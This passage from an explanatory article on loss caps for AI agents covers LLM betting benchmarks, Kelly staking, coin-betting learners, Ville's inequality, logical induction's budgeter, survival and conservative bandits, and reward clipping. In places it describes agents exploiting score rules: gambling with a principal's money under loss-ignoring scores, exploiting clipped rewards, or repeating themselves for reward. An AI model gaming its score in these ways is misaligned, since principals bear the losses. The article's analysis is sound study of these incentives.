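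Poor staking added to the losses. Nearly every model discussed the Kelly rule in its reasoning, but in 9 of the 25 runs the model used no principled method to size its bets. In 7 runs the model wrote Kelly code and never called it. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for quarter-Kelly stakes but failed to connect it to its betting loop, and it finished that run by accidentally betting about £114,000, 98% of its remaining money, on Burnley against Luton. A wrapper that rejected any stake above, say, 5% of the bankroll would have blocked the bet without needing any information about football.

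People did somewhat better on the same task. A specialist with two years' experience of football modelling and a week to prepare made 5.1% from just 39 bets, although by that strategy's own probabilities it had a 38% chance of losing money. An AI researcher new to betting lost 4.3%. Each is a single result from one season, and Grady and colleagues don't treat them as strong evidence. The season predates the models' training cutoffs, so a model could have remembered some match results. The researchers told the models to follow rule-based strategies and saw no sign of cheating, and the models' heavy losses suggest that remembering any results helped little.

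Newer models did better in a different test during the summer. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) asked four AI systems to forecast each of the 104 matches about a day before kick-off and stake up to $100 of virtual money on it. Grok earned 10.3% on the money it staked, GPT-5.5 earned 8.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 3.7%, while Claude Opus 4.8 lost 18.1%.

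These profits are weak evidence of betting skill. None of the four models forecast more accurately than the market overall, and favourites won more often than their odds implied. Staking $100 on the favourite in every match would have earned $1,041, more than any of the models made, for a return of about 10%.

The differences came mainly from staking, because the four systems picked the same most likely result in 92% of matches. Ding and colleagues describe Grok's stakes as Kelly-like because they rose with its confidence, with a correlation of 0.85. But the Kelly stake depends on the edge, so it is zero for a team with an 80% chance of winning if the odds also imply 80%. Grok's stakes had a correlation of only 0.13 with its claimed edge. Claude often bet against the market, staking more on unlikely results when it gave them a higher probability than the odds implied. This is closer to Kelly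 staking, but Claude's claimed edges were mostly wrong, and it lost money by betting on them.

Gemini 3.1 Pro took part in both tests. It lost an average of 66% of its bankroll in KellyBench but made a small profit at the World Cup, where it could stake up to $100 on each match and staked $84 on average. The limit reset for every match, so a loss never reduced the amount available for the next bet. Staking the same share of a single bankroll on each match would probably have ruined it.

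## Learning from a fixed bankroll

An agent needs to know the odds to use the Kelly stake, and in a new task it has to learn them while it bets. Online learning, the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns and acts in the same run, has rules for betting under these conditions. The learner stakes only a fraction of its current wealth, so it cannot lose more than its starting sum. The guarantees for these rules hold for every sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an opponent.

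### The Krichevsky–Trofimov bettor

Orabona and Pál (2016), in *Coin Betting and Parameter-Free Online Learning*, describe a betting game. In each round the learner stakes part of its wealth on heads or tails at even odds, and it cannot borrow to bet more. It then sees the outcome, +1 for heads or −1 for tails, and wins or loses the stake.

The Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) bettor plays each round in three steps:

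1. Add up all the earlier outcomes.
2. Divide the sum by the number of the current round. This gives the fraction of wealth to stake, on heads if it is positive and on tails if it is negative.
3. See the outcome, and add the stake to the wealth or subtract it.

Starting with a wealth of 1, the bettor does the following when the outcomes are +1, +1, −1, +1, +1.

| Round | Sum of earlier outcomes | Fraction staked | Stake on heads | Outcome | Wealth afterwards |
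|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 | +1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 0.125 | +1 | 0.625 |
| 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 0.25 | +1 | 0.875 |

Before round *t* the sum is at most *t* − 1, so the fraction is always below 1 and the bettor never goes broke. But it can still lose a lot in one round. It lost two-thirds of its wealth in round 3, which is why it ended down 12.5% even though heads came up four times out of five. Four heads and one tail give a final wealth of 0.875 in any order.

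The rule is the Kelly stake for an even-money bet, using an estimated chance of heads. Before round *t*, the bettor estimates this chance as the number of heads so far plus one half, divided by *t*. It then stakes a fraction of its bankroll equal to twice the estimate minus one. Adding the half pulls the estimate slightly towards 50%.

Orabona and Pál compare the bettor's results with those from betting the best fixed fraction, which nobody can know until the game is over. After *T* rounds, the KT bettor has at least 1/(2√*T*) of the wealth that fraction would have produced. In the five-round example, the best fraction was 60%, which would have turned 1 into 2.62. The KT bettor was therefore guaranteed at least 0.59 and ended with somewhat more. Over 100 rounds, $100 grows or shrinks as follows.

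| Heads in 100 rounds | Best fixed stake | Result with that stake | Result with KT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | $100 | $8 |
| 60 | 20% | $749 | $60 |
| 70 | 40% | $375,000 | $29,800 |

Learning the odds is expensive in a short game. After 100 rounds with 60 heads, the KT bettor is still down 40%, and with 50 heads it has lost nearly everything. But learning shrinks its bankroll by a factor that grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, while the winnings from a biased coin grow exponentially. After 1,000 rounds with 600 heads, it would have about $1.4 billion.

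### From wealth to regret

Regret is the gap between what a learner earned and what a chosen comparison strategy would have earned. Here the comparison strategy stakes the same amount *u* on heads in every round, whatever its wealth (a negative *u* means tails). If the outcomes add up to *G*, it earns *uG*, so

regret(*u*) = *uG* − the learner's earnings

In the five-round example, *G* is 3 and the learner lost 0.125. Its regret is 3.125 against staking 1 on heads every time, and 0.125 against doing nothing. The strategy of always staking 1 on heads has no loss cap, so it would have lost 5 if every toss had come up tails.

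Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, a textbook, shows how a promise about wealth becomes a limit on regret. A KT bettor that starts with *ε* always has a final wealth of at least

*F*(*G*) = *ε* × exp(*G*²/2*T*) / (*e*√*T*)

It therefore earns at least *F*(*G*) − *ε*, and its regret is at most *uG* − *F*(*G*) + *ε*. As *G* grows, *uG* rises in a straight line, but *F*(*G*) rises exponentially and eventually overtakes it. The difference between them has a largest possible value, whatever the outcomes are, and working out an upper limit for it gives

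regret(*u*) ≤ |*u*| × √(2*T* ln(1 + *e*|*u*|*T*/*ε*)) + *ε*

The limit on regret grows only slightly faster than √*T*, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. It holds for every *u* at once, even though the learner never chooses a *u* to aim for.

The outcomes can be any numbers between −1 and 1, so the rule is useful for more than coin flips. For example, a learner looking for a good price can treat its stake as the price and the slope of its error as the outcome of the coin flip. In Orabona's illustration, the best value is 10 and the learner starts at zero. The KT rule moves towards 10 exponentially fast, overshoots, and then shrinks its steps without any tuning.

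The usual method for such problems, gradient descent, moves the learner's position by each outcome multiplied by a learning rate, which someone has to choose in advance. The right rate depends on how far the best strategy is from the starting point, which the learner has yet to discover. The table gives upper limits on regret over 10,000 rounds for gradient descent with two learning rates and for a KT bettor that starts with a bankroll of 1.

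| Comparison strategy | Gradient descent tuned for a stake of 1 | Gradient descent tuned for a stake of 100 | KT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50 | 5,000 | 1 |
| Stake 1 every round | 100 | 5,000 | 453 |
| Stake 100 every round | 500,000 | 10,000 | 54,400 |

Gradient descent does better than KT when its tuning happens to be right, and much worse when the tuning is far too low. The bound on its loss compared with doing nothing also grows with the length of the run, while the KT bettor's bound stays at 1.

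### What the cap costs

Capping losses adds a logarithm to the regret limit, which makes the KT bettor's limit against a stake of 100 more than five times that of well-tuned gradient descent. A better rule could reduce this increase but not remove it, and Orabona's proof shows why.

A learner that must never lose more than *ε* on any sequence can't stake more than *ε* plus its earnings so far, because the next outcome could go against it. It is therefore betting from a bankroll, even if it wasn't designed to. If the bankroll is small, the learner has to start with small stakes and needs time to build them up to match a strategy with much larger ones. Orabona proves that if the cap stays fixed as the number of rounds *T* grows, some sequence of outcomes makes the regret against a given nonzero stake grow like √(*T* ln *T*) instead of √*T*.

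Reducing the starting sum has a fairly small effect by this measure. If the KT bettor starts with 0.01 instead of 1, its greatest possible loss falls by 99%, but its limit against a stake of 1 over 10,000 rounds rises only from 453 to 544. Wealth grows exponentially on a biased coin, so a learner that starts with a hundredth of the money needs only about 230 extra rounds at 60% heads to reach the same wealth. The difference is much more obvious in a short run, because every stake is proportional to the starting sum and the poorer learner earns exactly a hundredth as much on the same outcomes.

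A principal may also want to keep part of the bankroll safe. The KT bettor loses almost all its money in a long game where heads and tails balance. Orabona gives a more cautious rule for a game of known length, which divides the sum of earlier outcomes by 2(*t* + *T*/4) instead of *t*. A bettor using this rule never stakes as much as half its wealth and always keeps at least 37% of its starting sum, but its wealth grows more slowly. With 70 heads in 100 rounds, the rule guarantees only a ninefold gain, while the KT bettor makes nearly 300 times its money.

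All of these guarantees require a known limit on the loss per unit staked. If the outcome in round 3 of the worked example had been −3, the bettor would have lost 3 with only 1.5 in hand, and someone else would have borne the remaining 1.5. Orabona notes that researchers call such rules "parameter-free" even when they need this limit in advance. For an agent that places orders, the principal can often set the limit by requiring full payment up front. Setting one is harder when an action can cause damage of unknown size.

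Low regret is also worth little if the comparison strategies are poor. *Parameter-free Online Linear Optimization with Side Information via Universal Coin Betting* (Ryu, Bhatt and Kim, 2022) gives the example of outcomes that alternate between plus and minus. No fixed stake earns anything over an even number of rounds, so a learner can have low regret and still miss an obvious pattern. The KT bettor misses the pattern and also loses money, turning $1 into 25 cents over ten rounds.

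The proposed remedy is to keep a separate sum of outcomes for each situation, such as "the last outcome was heads", while betting from one shared bankroll. On the same ten rounds, this version turns $1 into about $34, and it still cannot lose more than the dollar. The cap therefore doesn't prevent the learner from using more complex strategies, although each extra situation takes time to learn.

### Growth as evidence of an edge

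A bettor that cannot borrow is unlikely to grow rich by luck alone. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that if every bet is fair or worse, the chance that the bettor's bankroll *ever* reaches *k* times its starting value is at most 1/*k*, a result known as Ville's inequality. For example, the chance of doubling the bankroll is at most 50%, and the chance of multiplying it by 100 is at most 1%.

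A bettor without an edge that stops once it has *k* times its starting sum has at most a 1/*k* chance of getting there. Its average final wealth cannot exceed its starting sum, and no run ends below zero, so *k* times the chance of success cannot exceed 1. Bold play on a fair coin reaches this limit exactly. An agent with $25 that needs $100 bets everything each time and must win twice in a row, which happens 25% of the time.

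The limit holds for any staking method and any length of run. A principal can therefore watch an agent's bankroll continuously and stop the test as soon as the result is convincing, though stopping this way would invalidate many ordinary statistical tests. An agent without an edge has at most a 5% chance of turning $100 into $2,000, so reaching $2,000 is evidence that it has one.

The same reasoning lets a principal test a claim about an agent by betting against it. Suppose a developer says that an agent succeeds in half of its tasks, independently each time. A KT bettor treats each success as heads. If the agent succeeds 70 times in 100, the bettor multiplies its money by 298. If the claim were true, the probability of such a gain would be at most about 0.3%. With 60 successes, the bettor ends with less than it started with, so its final wealth is no evidence against the claim. An ordinary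 test fixed in advance at 100 tasks would give a borderline p-value of about 0.06 for the same result. The betting test is somewhat less sensitive because it allows the principal to stop at any time.

Orabona uses this link to construct ranges for an unknown average that stay valid throughout a run. The range contains every value that the bettor has not yet made a large profit by betting against. One version gives a useful range after a single observation, when many standard formulas still give a range wider than the whole set of possible values.

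Ville's inequality can fail if someone else pays part of the losses. In the coin game, an agent with $1 that flips the golden coin reaches $11 half of the time, although the inequality would limit the chance to one in eleven. Growth is evidence of an edge only if the agent paid all its losses from its own bankroll and nobody topped the bankroll up. The principal must also have chosen the agent before seeing the results, because the luckiest of many agents can grow rich without an edge. Even then, growth is only evidence of an edge over the odds on offer, which a crude rule such as always backing the favourite may have if the odds are wrong.

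### Pooling capped traders

Learners with capped losses are easy to combine. If two learners can each lose at most *ε*, a principal can add their bets together. By Orabona's proof, the combined regret is then at most the smaller of their two regret bounds plus *ε*, because the weaker learner can lose no more than its starting bankroll.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) extends this idea to infinitely many learners. It describes a reasoner that must give probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Each statement corresponds to a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner's probabilities are the prices. The reasoner does well if no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits from those prices while risking only a limited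 amount.

The limit on risk is essential because a trader that can risk unlimited money may profit without showing that the prices are wrong. *Logical Induction* (2016), the longer account of the theory, describes a trader that buys 10 shares and sells them at a profit, then does the same with 100 shares, then 1,000. Each batch puts more money at risk than the last, so the trader's possible losses have no limit.

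The paper uses a wrapper called the budgeter to construct a reasoner that meets the standard. The budgeter takes any trader and a budget *b*, and checks each trade in advance against every "world", meaning every way of marking statements true or false that fits what the reasoner has proved so far.

- If the trade could not take the trader's total loss past *b* in any world, the budgeter leaves it alone.
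- If it could, the budgeter scales the trade down until the worst possible total loss is exactly *b*.
- If the trader's own unscaled trades would already have lost *b* or more in some world that was possible at the time, the budgeter blocks all its further trades.

Suppose a trader has a budget of $10, is down $4 in its worst world, and proposes a trade that would lose another $12 there. The trader has $6 left in that world, so the budgeter halves the trade. The next day the budgeter stops the trader for good, because the original trades would have lost $16 in that world, more than its budget.

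The budgeter acts before each trade, so losses never exceed the limit, whereas a forced stop checks the balance afterwards and can let losses exceed it. The budgeter also counts the full loss in the worst possible outcome, however improbable, so a trader cannot get around the limit by shifting losses into rare events, as it can with expected shortfall. Both advantages depend on knowing how much each trade could lose, which is easy with shares that pay either $0 or $1.

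The budgeter can also stop a good trader too early, over a loss in a world that a later proof rules out. *Logical Induction* deals with this by giving every trader every whole-number budget at once. Trader number *k* with budget *b* enters the pool with its trades multiplied by 2^(−*k*−*b*), so that copy can lose at most *b* × 2^(−*k*−*b*). Added over all traders and all budgets, the greatest possible loss is

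(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) × (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + …) = 1 × 2 = 2

The pool can therefore never lose more than $2, even though it is infinite and includes every reckless trader that an efficient program can describe. If any single trader can make unlimited profits at limited risk, one of its copies has a large enough budget to trade freely, and the pool's profits are unlimited too, though they may take a long time to appear. For example, the copy of trader 10 with a $5 budget has a weight of 1 in 32,768, so it must earn about $65,500 before scaling to cover the most the rest of the pool could lose.

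The construction then sets each day's prices so that the pool can gain at most $1 from its trades over all time. No trader in the pool can then make unlimited profits at limited risk, so the reasoner meets the standard. This proves that such a reasoner is possible, but it does not provide a practical method. The paper's algorithm is designed for clarity rather than speed, and no computable formula can predict how long the prices will take to settle.

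### Why this cap does not invite gambling

The KT bettor pays every loss from its own wealth, so its capped payoff equals its true payoff. Unlike the agent in the survival model, it can't escape part of a loss by taking a larger gamble.

The bettor also follows a fixed rule instead of looking for the stake with the highest expected payoff. It stakes the same fraction of its bankroll after the same outcomes, however many rounds remain, and it doesn't raise its stake after a loss to win the money back. The traders in *Logical Induction* are fixed programs too. Some of them bet recklessly, but the budgeter doesn't cause this.

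The guarantee holds for every sequence of outcomes, not just on average, so the learner never loses more than its starting sum, even in an unlikely sequence.

A principal can easily bring back the incentive to gamble by giving a bankroll to an agent that maximises a score which ignores losses. Suppose the principal gives the agent $1 and scores it on its profits, but counts a loss as zero. Staking the whole dollar on a fair coin then has an average score of 0.5, while staking nothing scores 0. The agent cannot overdraw, but it has the same reason to gamble as an agent with limited liability, because the lost dollar belongs to the principal. The score has to count any loss of the starting sum against the agent, as well as limit the loss to that sum.

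## Exploring when the budget can run out

Most agents learn only about the actions they take, unlike the coin bettor of the previous section, which sees how every toss lands even when it stakes nothing. A purchasing agent that never orders from a new supplier, for example, doesn't find out whether the supplier is any good. Researchers study this as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. In each round the learner picks one of several actions, whose average rewards it doesn't know, and sees only the reward of the action it picked. It has to explore by trying unfamiliar actions, and exploit by repeating those that have given high rewards. A loss cap limits how much the agent loses when a trial fails, but if the cap is a forced stop, one failure can also end the learning.

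### When a small budget encourages exploration

Suppose a safe action earns $1 a round. An untried action is equally likely to be one that earns a steady profit every round or one that loses $10 every round, so a single trial shows which it is. The agent has a budget of *b* and *N* rounds left, and the run ends early if the budget runs out.

An agent with plenty of money loses $10 in a failed trial, then goes back to the safe action and earns *N* − 1. If the budget is $10 or less, the agent loses only *b*, but it also loses those later earnings. The small budget therefore makes the trial more attractive when

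10 − *b* > *N* − 1

The left side is the excess loss, and the right side is the future income the agent loses if it is ruined. An agent with $1 is more willing to explore than a rich one if fewer than ten rounds remain, and less willing if more than ten remain.

For example, suppose the untried action earns $4 a round if it is good, and three rounds remain. The agent with $1 expects (12 − 1)/2 = $5.50 from trying it and $3 from playing safe, so it tries it. A rich agent expects only $2 from trying it, so it plays safe.

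Now suppose the good version earns $1.50 a round and 100 rounds remain. A rich agent expects $119.50 from trying the action immediately and $100 from playing safe. The agent with $1 expects only $74.50 from trying it immediately. It does better to play safe for ten rounds, which brings its budget to $11, and then run the trial when it can survive a failure. It expects $117 from this plan, only $2.50 less than the rich agent expects from an immediate trial.

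With a large budget, neither effect matters, and the agent can explore as if it had no cap. Exploring is harder when the budget is small and the run is long, because the agent has much to learn and can make only a few mistakes before the budget runs out.

### Survival bandits

Perotto, Bourgais and colleagues (2019), in *Open Problem*, asked how a learner should act when its rewards are added to its budget and it must stop once the budget runs out. Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, gave an answer for rewards of −1, 0 or +1 and a starting budget of *B*.

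Ordinary bandit algorithms guarantee that regret, measured against always playing the best action, grows more slowly than the number of rounds, because each mistake loses a limited amount of reward and mistakes become rarer. In a survival bandit, an early mistake can ruin the learner, which then loses the reward from every later round. If exploration raises the chance of ruin by one percentage point, the learner loses, on average, about 1% of what it would have earned, however long the run, so regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

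Riou and colleagues prove that no policy avoids this in every environment. They look instead for a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some.

Their starting point is the chance of ruin from playing one action forever. If the action wins more often than it loses, that chance is

(chance of −1 ÷ chance of +1)^*B*

and otherwise ruin is certain in the long run. A family of policies called EXPLOIT divides the budget among the actions and stops playing an action once it has lost its share. The learner is ruined only if every action loses its share, so its chance of ruin is the product of the separate chances. In one of the paper's simulations, the learner has a budget of 9 and three actions, which gives each action a share of 3.

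| Action | Chance of −1 | Chance of +1 | Average reward | Chance of losing its share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 0.10 | 51.2% |
| B | 5% | 10% | 0.05 | 12.5% |
| C | 60% | 40% | −0.20 | 100% |

The product is 6.4%. A learner that knew the odds could put the whole budget on B, the safest action, and be ruined only 0.2% of the time, so nearly all of the risk comes from having to learn the odds. Riou and colleagues prove that any policy with a lower chance of ruin than EXPLOIT for some sets of actions has a higher chance for others.

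The drawback of this safety is that EXPLOIT gives up on good actions after an unlucky start. If the learner drops A and settles on B, it earns half as much for the rest of the run. A modified version, EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE, restarts exploration when the budget has grown far beyond its starting size, and gives every action a new, larger share. With a starting budget of 9 and the policy's tuning parameter at its lowest setting, the first restart comes when the budget passes 81. By the paper's formula, the restarts in this example add less than one in a billion to the chance of ruin. The policy is Pareto-optimal when the parameter is set to the logarithm of the run's length.

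In 200 simulated runs of up to 20,000 rounds, a standard algorithm called UCB, which picks the action with the highest plausible average, ran out of budget 10% of the time. A version of Thompson sampling, another standard method, ran out 30% of the time. EXPLOIT, with UCB choosing among the surviving actions, ran out 5.5% of the time, and the restarting version ran out between 4.5% and 8% of the time, depending on its setting. With so few runs, differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance, but Thompson sampling's much higher rate could not.

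These learners never lose more than their budget, because they lose at most 1 at a time from a whole-number balance. The results therefore cover the threat of ruin but not limited liability.

### Conservative bandits

A learner that already has a reliable action can use the reward from that action to offset losses from exploring. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a company that wants to test new web pages without its revenue ever falling more than 10% below the current level. At every point, the learner's total expected reward must therefore be at least 90% of what the company's current page, the baseline, would have earned by then.

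Suppose the baseline earns 1 a round, an untried action may earn 0, and the required total rises by 0.9 every round. Each baseline round adds 0.1 to the learner's surplus over the required total. A trial that earns nothing reduces that surplus by 0.9, which takes nine baseline rounds to build up. After *n* baseline rounds, the learner can make at most *n*/9 such trials without falling below the required total.

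| Baseline rounds so far | Amount banked | Trials affordable if each earns 0 | Trials affordable if each earns 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 10 | 11 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 111 | 250 |

A learner that knows nothing about an action has to plan for the zero column. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, works as follows in each round:

1. UCB proposes an action.
2. The algorithm adds up a pessimistic estimate of the learner's total reward, including the proposed action.
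3. If the estimate meets the 90% requirement, the learner takes the proposed action. Otherwise it plays the baseline.

The algorithm revalues past trials as evidence arrives. If the pessimistic estimate for an action rises from 0 to 0.5, each of its earlier trials counts as a loss of 0.4 instead of 0.9, which frees savings for more exploration. Trying an action with a pessimistic estimate of 0.9 or more uses no savings.

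With high probability, the learner meets the requirement in every round. Its regret is at most that of ordinary UCB plus an extra term, roughly proportional to

number of untried actions ÷ (permitted shortfall × baseline reward)

This extra term grows only logarithmically with the length of the run, but cutting the permitted shortfall from 10% to 1% makes it ten times larger. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. A simpler plan, which plays the baseline until it has built up enough budget for all future exploration, multiplies the main part of the regret instead of adding to it. For a baseline reward of 0.5 and a permitted shortfall of 10%, the multiplier is about 20.

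The requirement applies to expected rewards, so bad luck can still push actual revenue below 90%. A company that can't tolerate that shortfall also needs a cash reserve.

Falling back on the baseline can also stop the learning. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) studies learners that show a user two options and see only which one the user prefers, the kind of feedback developers use to fine-tune language models. If the learner falls back by showing the baseline twice, the user's choice is random and carries no information. The paper's algorithm pairs the baseline with an option it is unsure about, so it keeps learning. For rewards that depend linearly on an option's features, the extra regret from caution doesn't grow with the length of the run.

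This remedy depends on judging each pair by its better option, so a user who sees one good answer and one terrible one counts as well served. That would be a poor measure if the terrible answer could do harm. Deb and colleagues also show that a safety test designed for numerical rewards, if applied unchanged to preferences, can make regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A wrapper that is safe for one kind of feedback may therefore prevent learning with another.

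The baseline's own reward may be uncertain too. Wu and colleagues estimate it as the run goes on, with little loss of performance. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) points out that separate pessimistic estimates for the baseline and the new action can count the same error twice. Estimating the difference directly gives a tighter test, and in Cheng's experiments the learner fell back on the baseline much less often.

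### Bandits with knapsacks

Many budgets only go down. A research agent with 1,000 paid database queries doesn't get more queries by finding something useful. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) models this as a problem where each action earns a reward and uses up one or more resources. The run stops when any resource runs out, and the learner tries to collect as much reward as possible before then.

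Exploration here takes up rounds and also uses resources that later rounds will need. The learner may also have to find a good mixture of actions rather than the best single action. Suppose there are ten resources with 100 units each, and ten actions that each earn 1 and use one unit of a different resource. Repeating one action earns 100 before its resource runs out, while rotating through all ten earns 1,000.

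One of the paper's algorithms puts a price on each resource and raises it faster for resources that the learner is using up quickly. It then picks the action that looks most cost-effective, using optimistic estimates of its reward and costs. If *m* is the number of actions, *B* the smallest budget and OPT the reward of the best policy that knows the odds, the share of OPT that the algorithm loses is at most about

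√(*m*/OPT) + √(*m*/*B*)

ignoring constants and logarithms. With ten actions, the second term is about 10% for a budget of 1,000 and 1% for a budget of 100,000. When the budget is not much larger than the number of actions, the guarantee says almost nothing. Badanidiyuru and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

Running out of budget is less harmful here than in a survival bandit, because a learner that has spent its budget well keeps all its rewards. But unspent budget is worth nothing to the learner, so it will spend $100 to earn a reward the principal values at $1 if it has no better use for the money, unless the principal also subtracts spending from the learner's score.

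A principal may also set aside a budget for testing before the real work starts, for example to choose among several candidate models. *Budgeted Bayesian Bandits for Future Utilization* (Guha, 2026) studies this case, where rewards during testing don't count. In one example, even the best testing plan leaves an average shortfall that never shrinks to zero, so a fixed testing budget may not be enough to identify the best candidate.

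### A cap on each trial or on the agent's whole life

Limiting the loss on each trial does not cap the total loss. A lifetime limit of $100 does, but if each failed trial loses $10, the agent may have to stop learning after ten failures, even if the next trial would have recovered all the losses.

Most guarantees for exploration depend on a limit to the damage from one trial. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that can either do nothing or act, and acting can cause unlimited harm. They prove that an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. Their cautious algorithm acts only in situations close enough to familiar ones, and it relies on similar situations having similar rewards. If every situation is far from any familiar one, no algorithm is guaranteed to learn when to act.

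A cap on each trial can supply the missing limit, but only if it limits the actual loss and not just the agent's score. The cap also has to cover losses that continue after the trial ends. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that a trial can leave the agent in a state where even the baseline performs badly.

A performance floor on every round is much stricter than one on the running total. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) describes the per-round floor as allowing "no free exploration", because the learner cannot offset a bad round with past gains. In the worked example, a 90% floor on every round would rule out the untried action forever, since it may earn 0.

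The learner can get around this if it can divide its actions. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) adds a small random variation to the baseline action. An advertiser could similarly put 10% of each day's spending into an untried campaign. If returns are proportional to spending, the advertiser still earns at least 90% of the baseline, and over 1,000 days it spends as much on the new campaign as it would in 100 days of full spending. An agent that must choose one supplier for a single order can't split its action this way.

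Between these extremes, *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) considers a floor that applies only at set checkpoints, such as every few days. With a checkpoint every 100 rounds, the learner in the worked example could start with ten trials and then make up the shortfall with 90 baseline rounds. It learns earlier, but revenue is zero during the trials.

Spending limits can also build up over time. *Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks* (Elumar, Tekin and Yağan, 2025) studies agents whose average spending must stay within a fixed allowance at every point in the run. With an allowance of $10 a round, an agent can take a $50 action only after saving for it. The paper's algorithm spends slightly less than the allowance so that it seldom has to skip a round. Its regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, as in earlier work on a single total budget, so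 the stricter limit does little harm to performance in the long run.

Dividing a budget in advance can make learning possible when conditions change unpredictably. *No-Regret Learning Under Adversarial Resource Constraints* (2025) gives the learner a spending plan that sets a budget for each round. The learner's regret, measured against the best fixed strategy that follows the same plan, then grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The result does not show whether the plan is good.

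### When to reset the budget

Resetting the budget after ruin lets the agent use what it has learned, but it also removes the main reason for caution. In the coin game, silver pays $1 and gold wins or loses $10. An agent with $1 and 100 rounds left starts with silver, because ruin would cost it too much future income. If the principal instead banks any winnings after each round and resets the budget to $1, gold is worth (10 − 1)/2 = $4.50 to the agent in every round, so the agent always chooses it and expects to make $450. The principal pays an average of $450 in excess losses, and the true average profit is zero, compared with $100 from silver.

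A reset removes the lost income on the right of the inequality at the start of this section but leaves the excess loss on the left. The incentive to gamble then returns at any horizon if a trial can lose more than the budget. If the agent must pay its largest possible loss in advance and its score counts every loss in full, there is no excess loss, and a reset only lets it continue learning.

A reset is safer still when it draws on the learner's earlier gains. EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE enlarges its exploration budget only after the learner has gained enough to cover the increase, and a conservative bandit can resume exploring only after the baseline has rebuilt its reserve. If the principal instead tops up the budget after every failure, the principal bears the added losses and should count the top-ups towards a lifetime limit.

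Resetting the budget on a fixed schedule can create a smaller version of the same problem. If an agent's budget returns to $1 every midnight whatever happened that day, running out loses it only the income it would have earned before midnight. By evening it has little left to lose, as it does near the end of a run.

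## Training with clipped rewards and forced stops

A cap during training affects what the agent learns, even if the agent never works out that the cap exists, because the training algorithm reinforces whatever scores well under the cap. Clipping the reward can reinforce an action that loses heavily on average, and a forced stop can reinforce giving up at once or never finishing.

### What a clipped reward teaches

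Suppose an action earns 1 nine times in ten and loses 50 otherwise. Its true mean reward is 0.9 − 5 = −4.1. If the training code clips losses at 1, the mean becomes 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the algorithm reinforces the action. More training doesn't correct the error, because the action's mean clipped reward is in fact positive.

Many systems clip gains as well as losses. This removes the incentive to place ever larger bets, since a coin toss for plus or minus 20 has a clipped mean of zero. But the agent learns to win as often as possible, whatever the amounts, so it favours frequent small gains with a rare large loss. This is the same pattern as the insurance sales that defeat a limit on expected shortfall. The agent also learns to refuse bets that usually lose but have a positive mean. For example, an action that wins 50 one time in ten and otherwise loses 1 has a true mean of 4.1, but a mean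 of −0.8 when rewards are clipped to ±1.

The clip usually applies to each step, not to the episode's total. If losses are clipped at 1 per step, one loss of 50 counts as 1, while five separate losses of 1 count as 5. An agent trained this way has a reason to let small problems build up into a single large one.

Clipping became common through agents that learned to play Atari video games. The highest possible scores in these games range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023). *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) counted every gain as 1 and every loss as −1 during training, so that one learning rate would suit all seven of its games. The paper acknowledged that this left the agent unable to distinguish large rewards from small ones. Mnih and colleagues kept the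 clipping in the 2015 version of the agent, known as DQN.

van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, removed the clip from a later version of DQN. In its place they used a method called Pop-Art, which tracks the typical size of the values the agent is learning and rescales them. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost up to 1,600. The clipped agent cared no more about ghosts than about pellets, while the unclipped one learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher.

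In Time Pilot, the unclipped agent went straight for the valuable mothership, while the clipped agent shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. The researchers attribute this result partly to short-sightedness, because both agents considered only the next dozen or so seconds. Across 57 games, the unclipped agent did at least as well as the clipped agent in 32, and the median difference was close to zero.

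Atari may be a lenient test of reward clipping. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) points out that collecting many rewards, whatever their size, happens to suit the design of many Atari games. The two examples from van Hasselt and colleagues both concern gains, so they are only indirect evidence about agents that can cause large losses.

Reward clipping is still standard in DQN training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) teaches it but warns that a clipped reward is not the game's score. Developers of language models also use clipping, often to limit gains. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a cap on the reward for each reasoning step, which closes a loophole that would let a model collect reward by repeating itself. Capping losses tends to create loopholes instead.

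If the only problem is the scale of the rewards, dividing them all by the same number is safer than clipping them. In the opening example, dividing by 50 gives a gain of 0.02 and a loss of 1, for a mean of −0.082, so the action still looks bad. Adding the same number to every reward is not safe when the agent can influence how long the episode lasts.

### Why the sign of the reward matters at a forced stop

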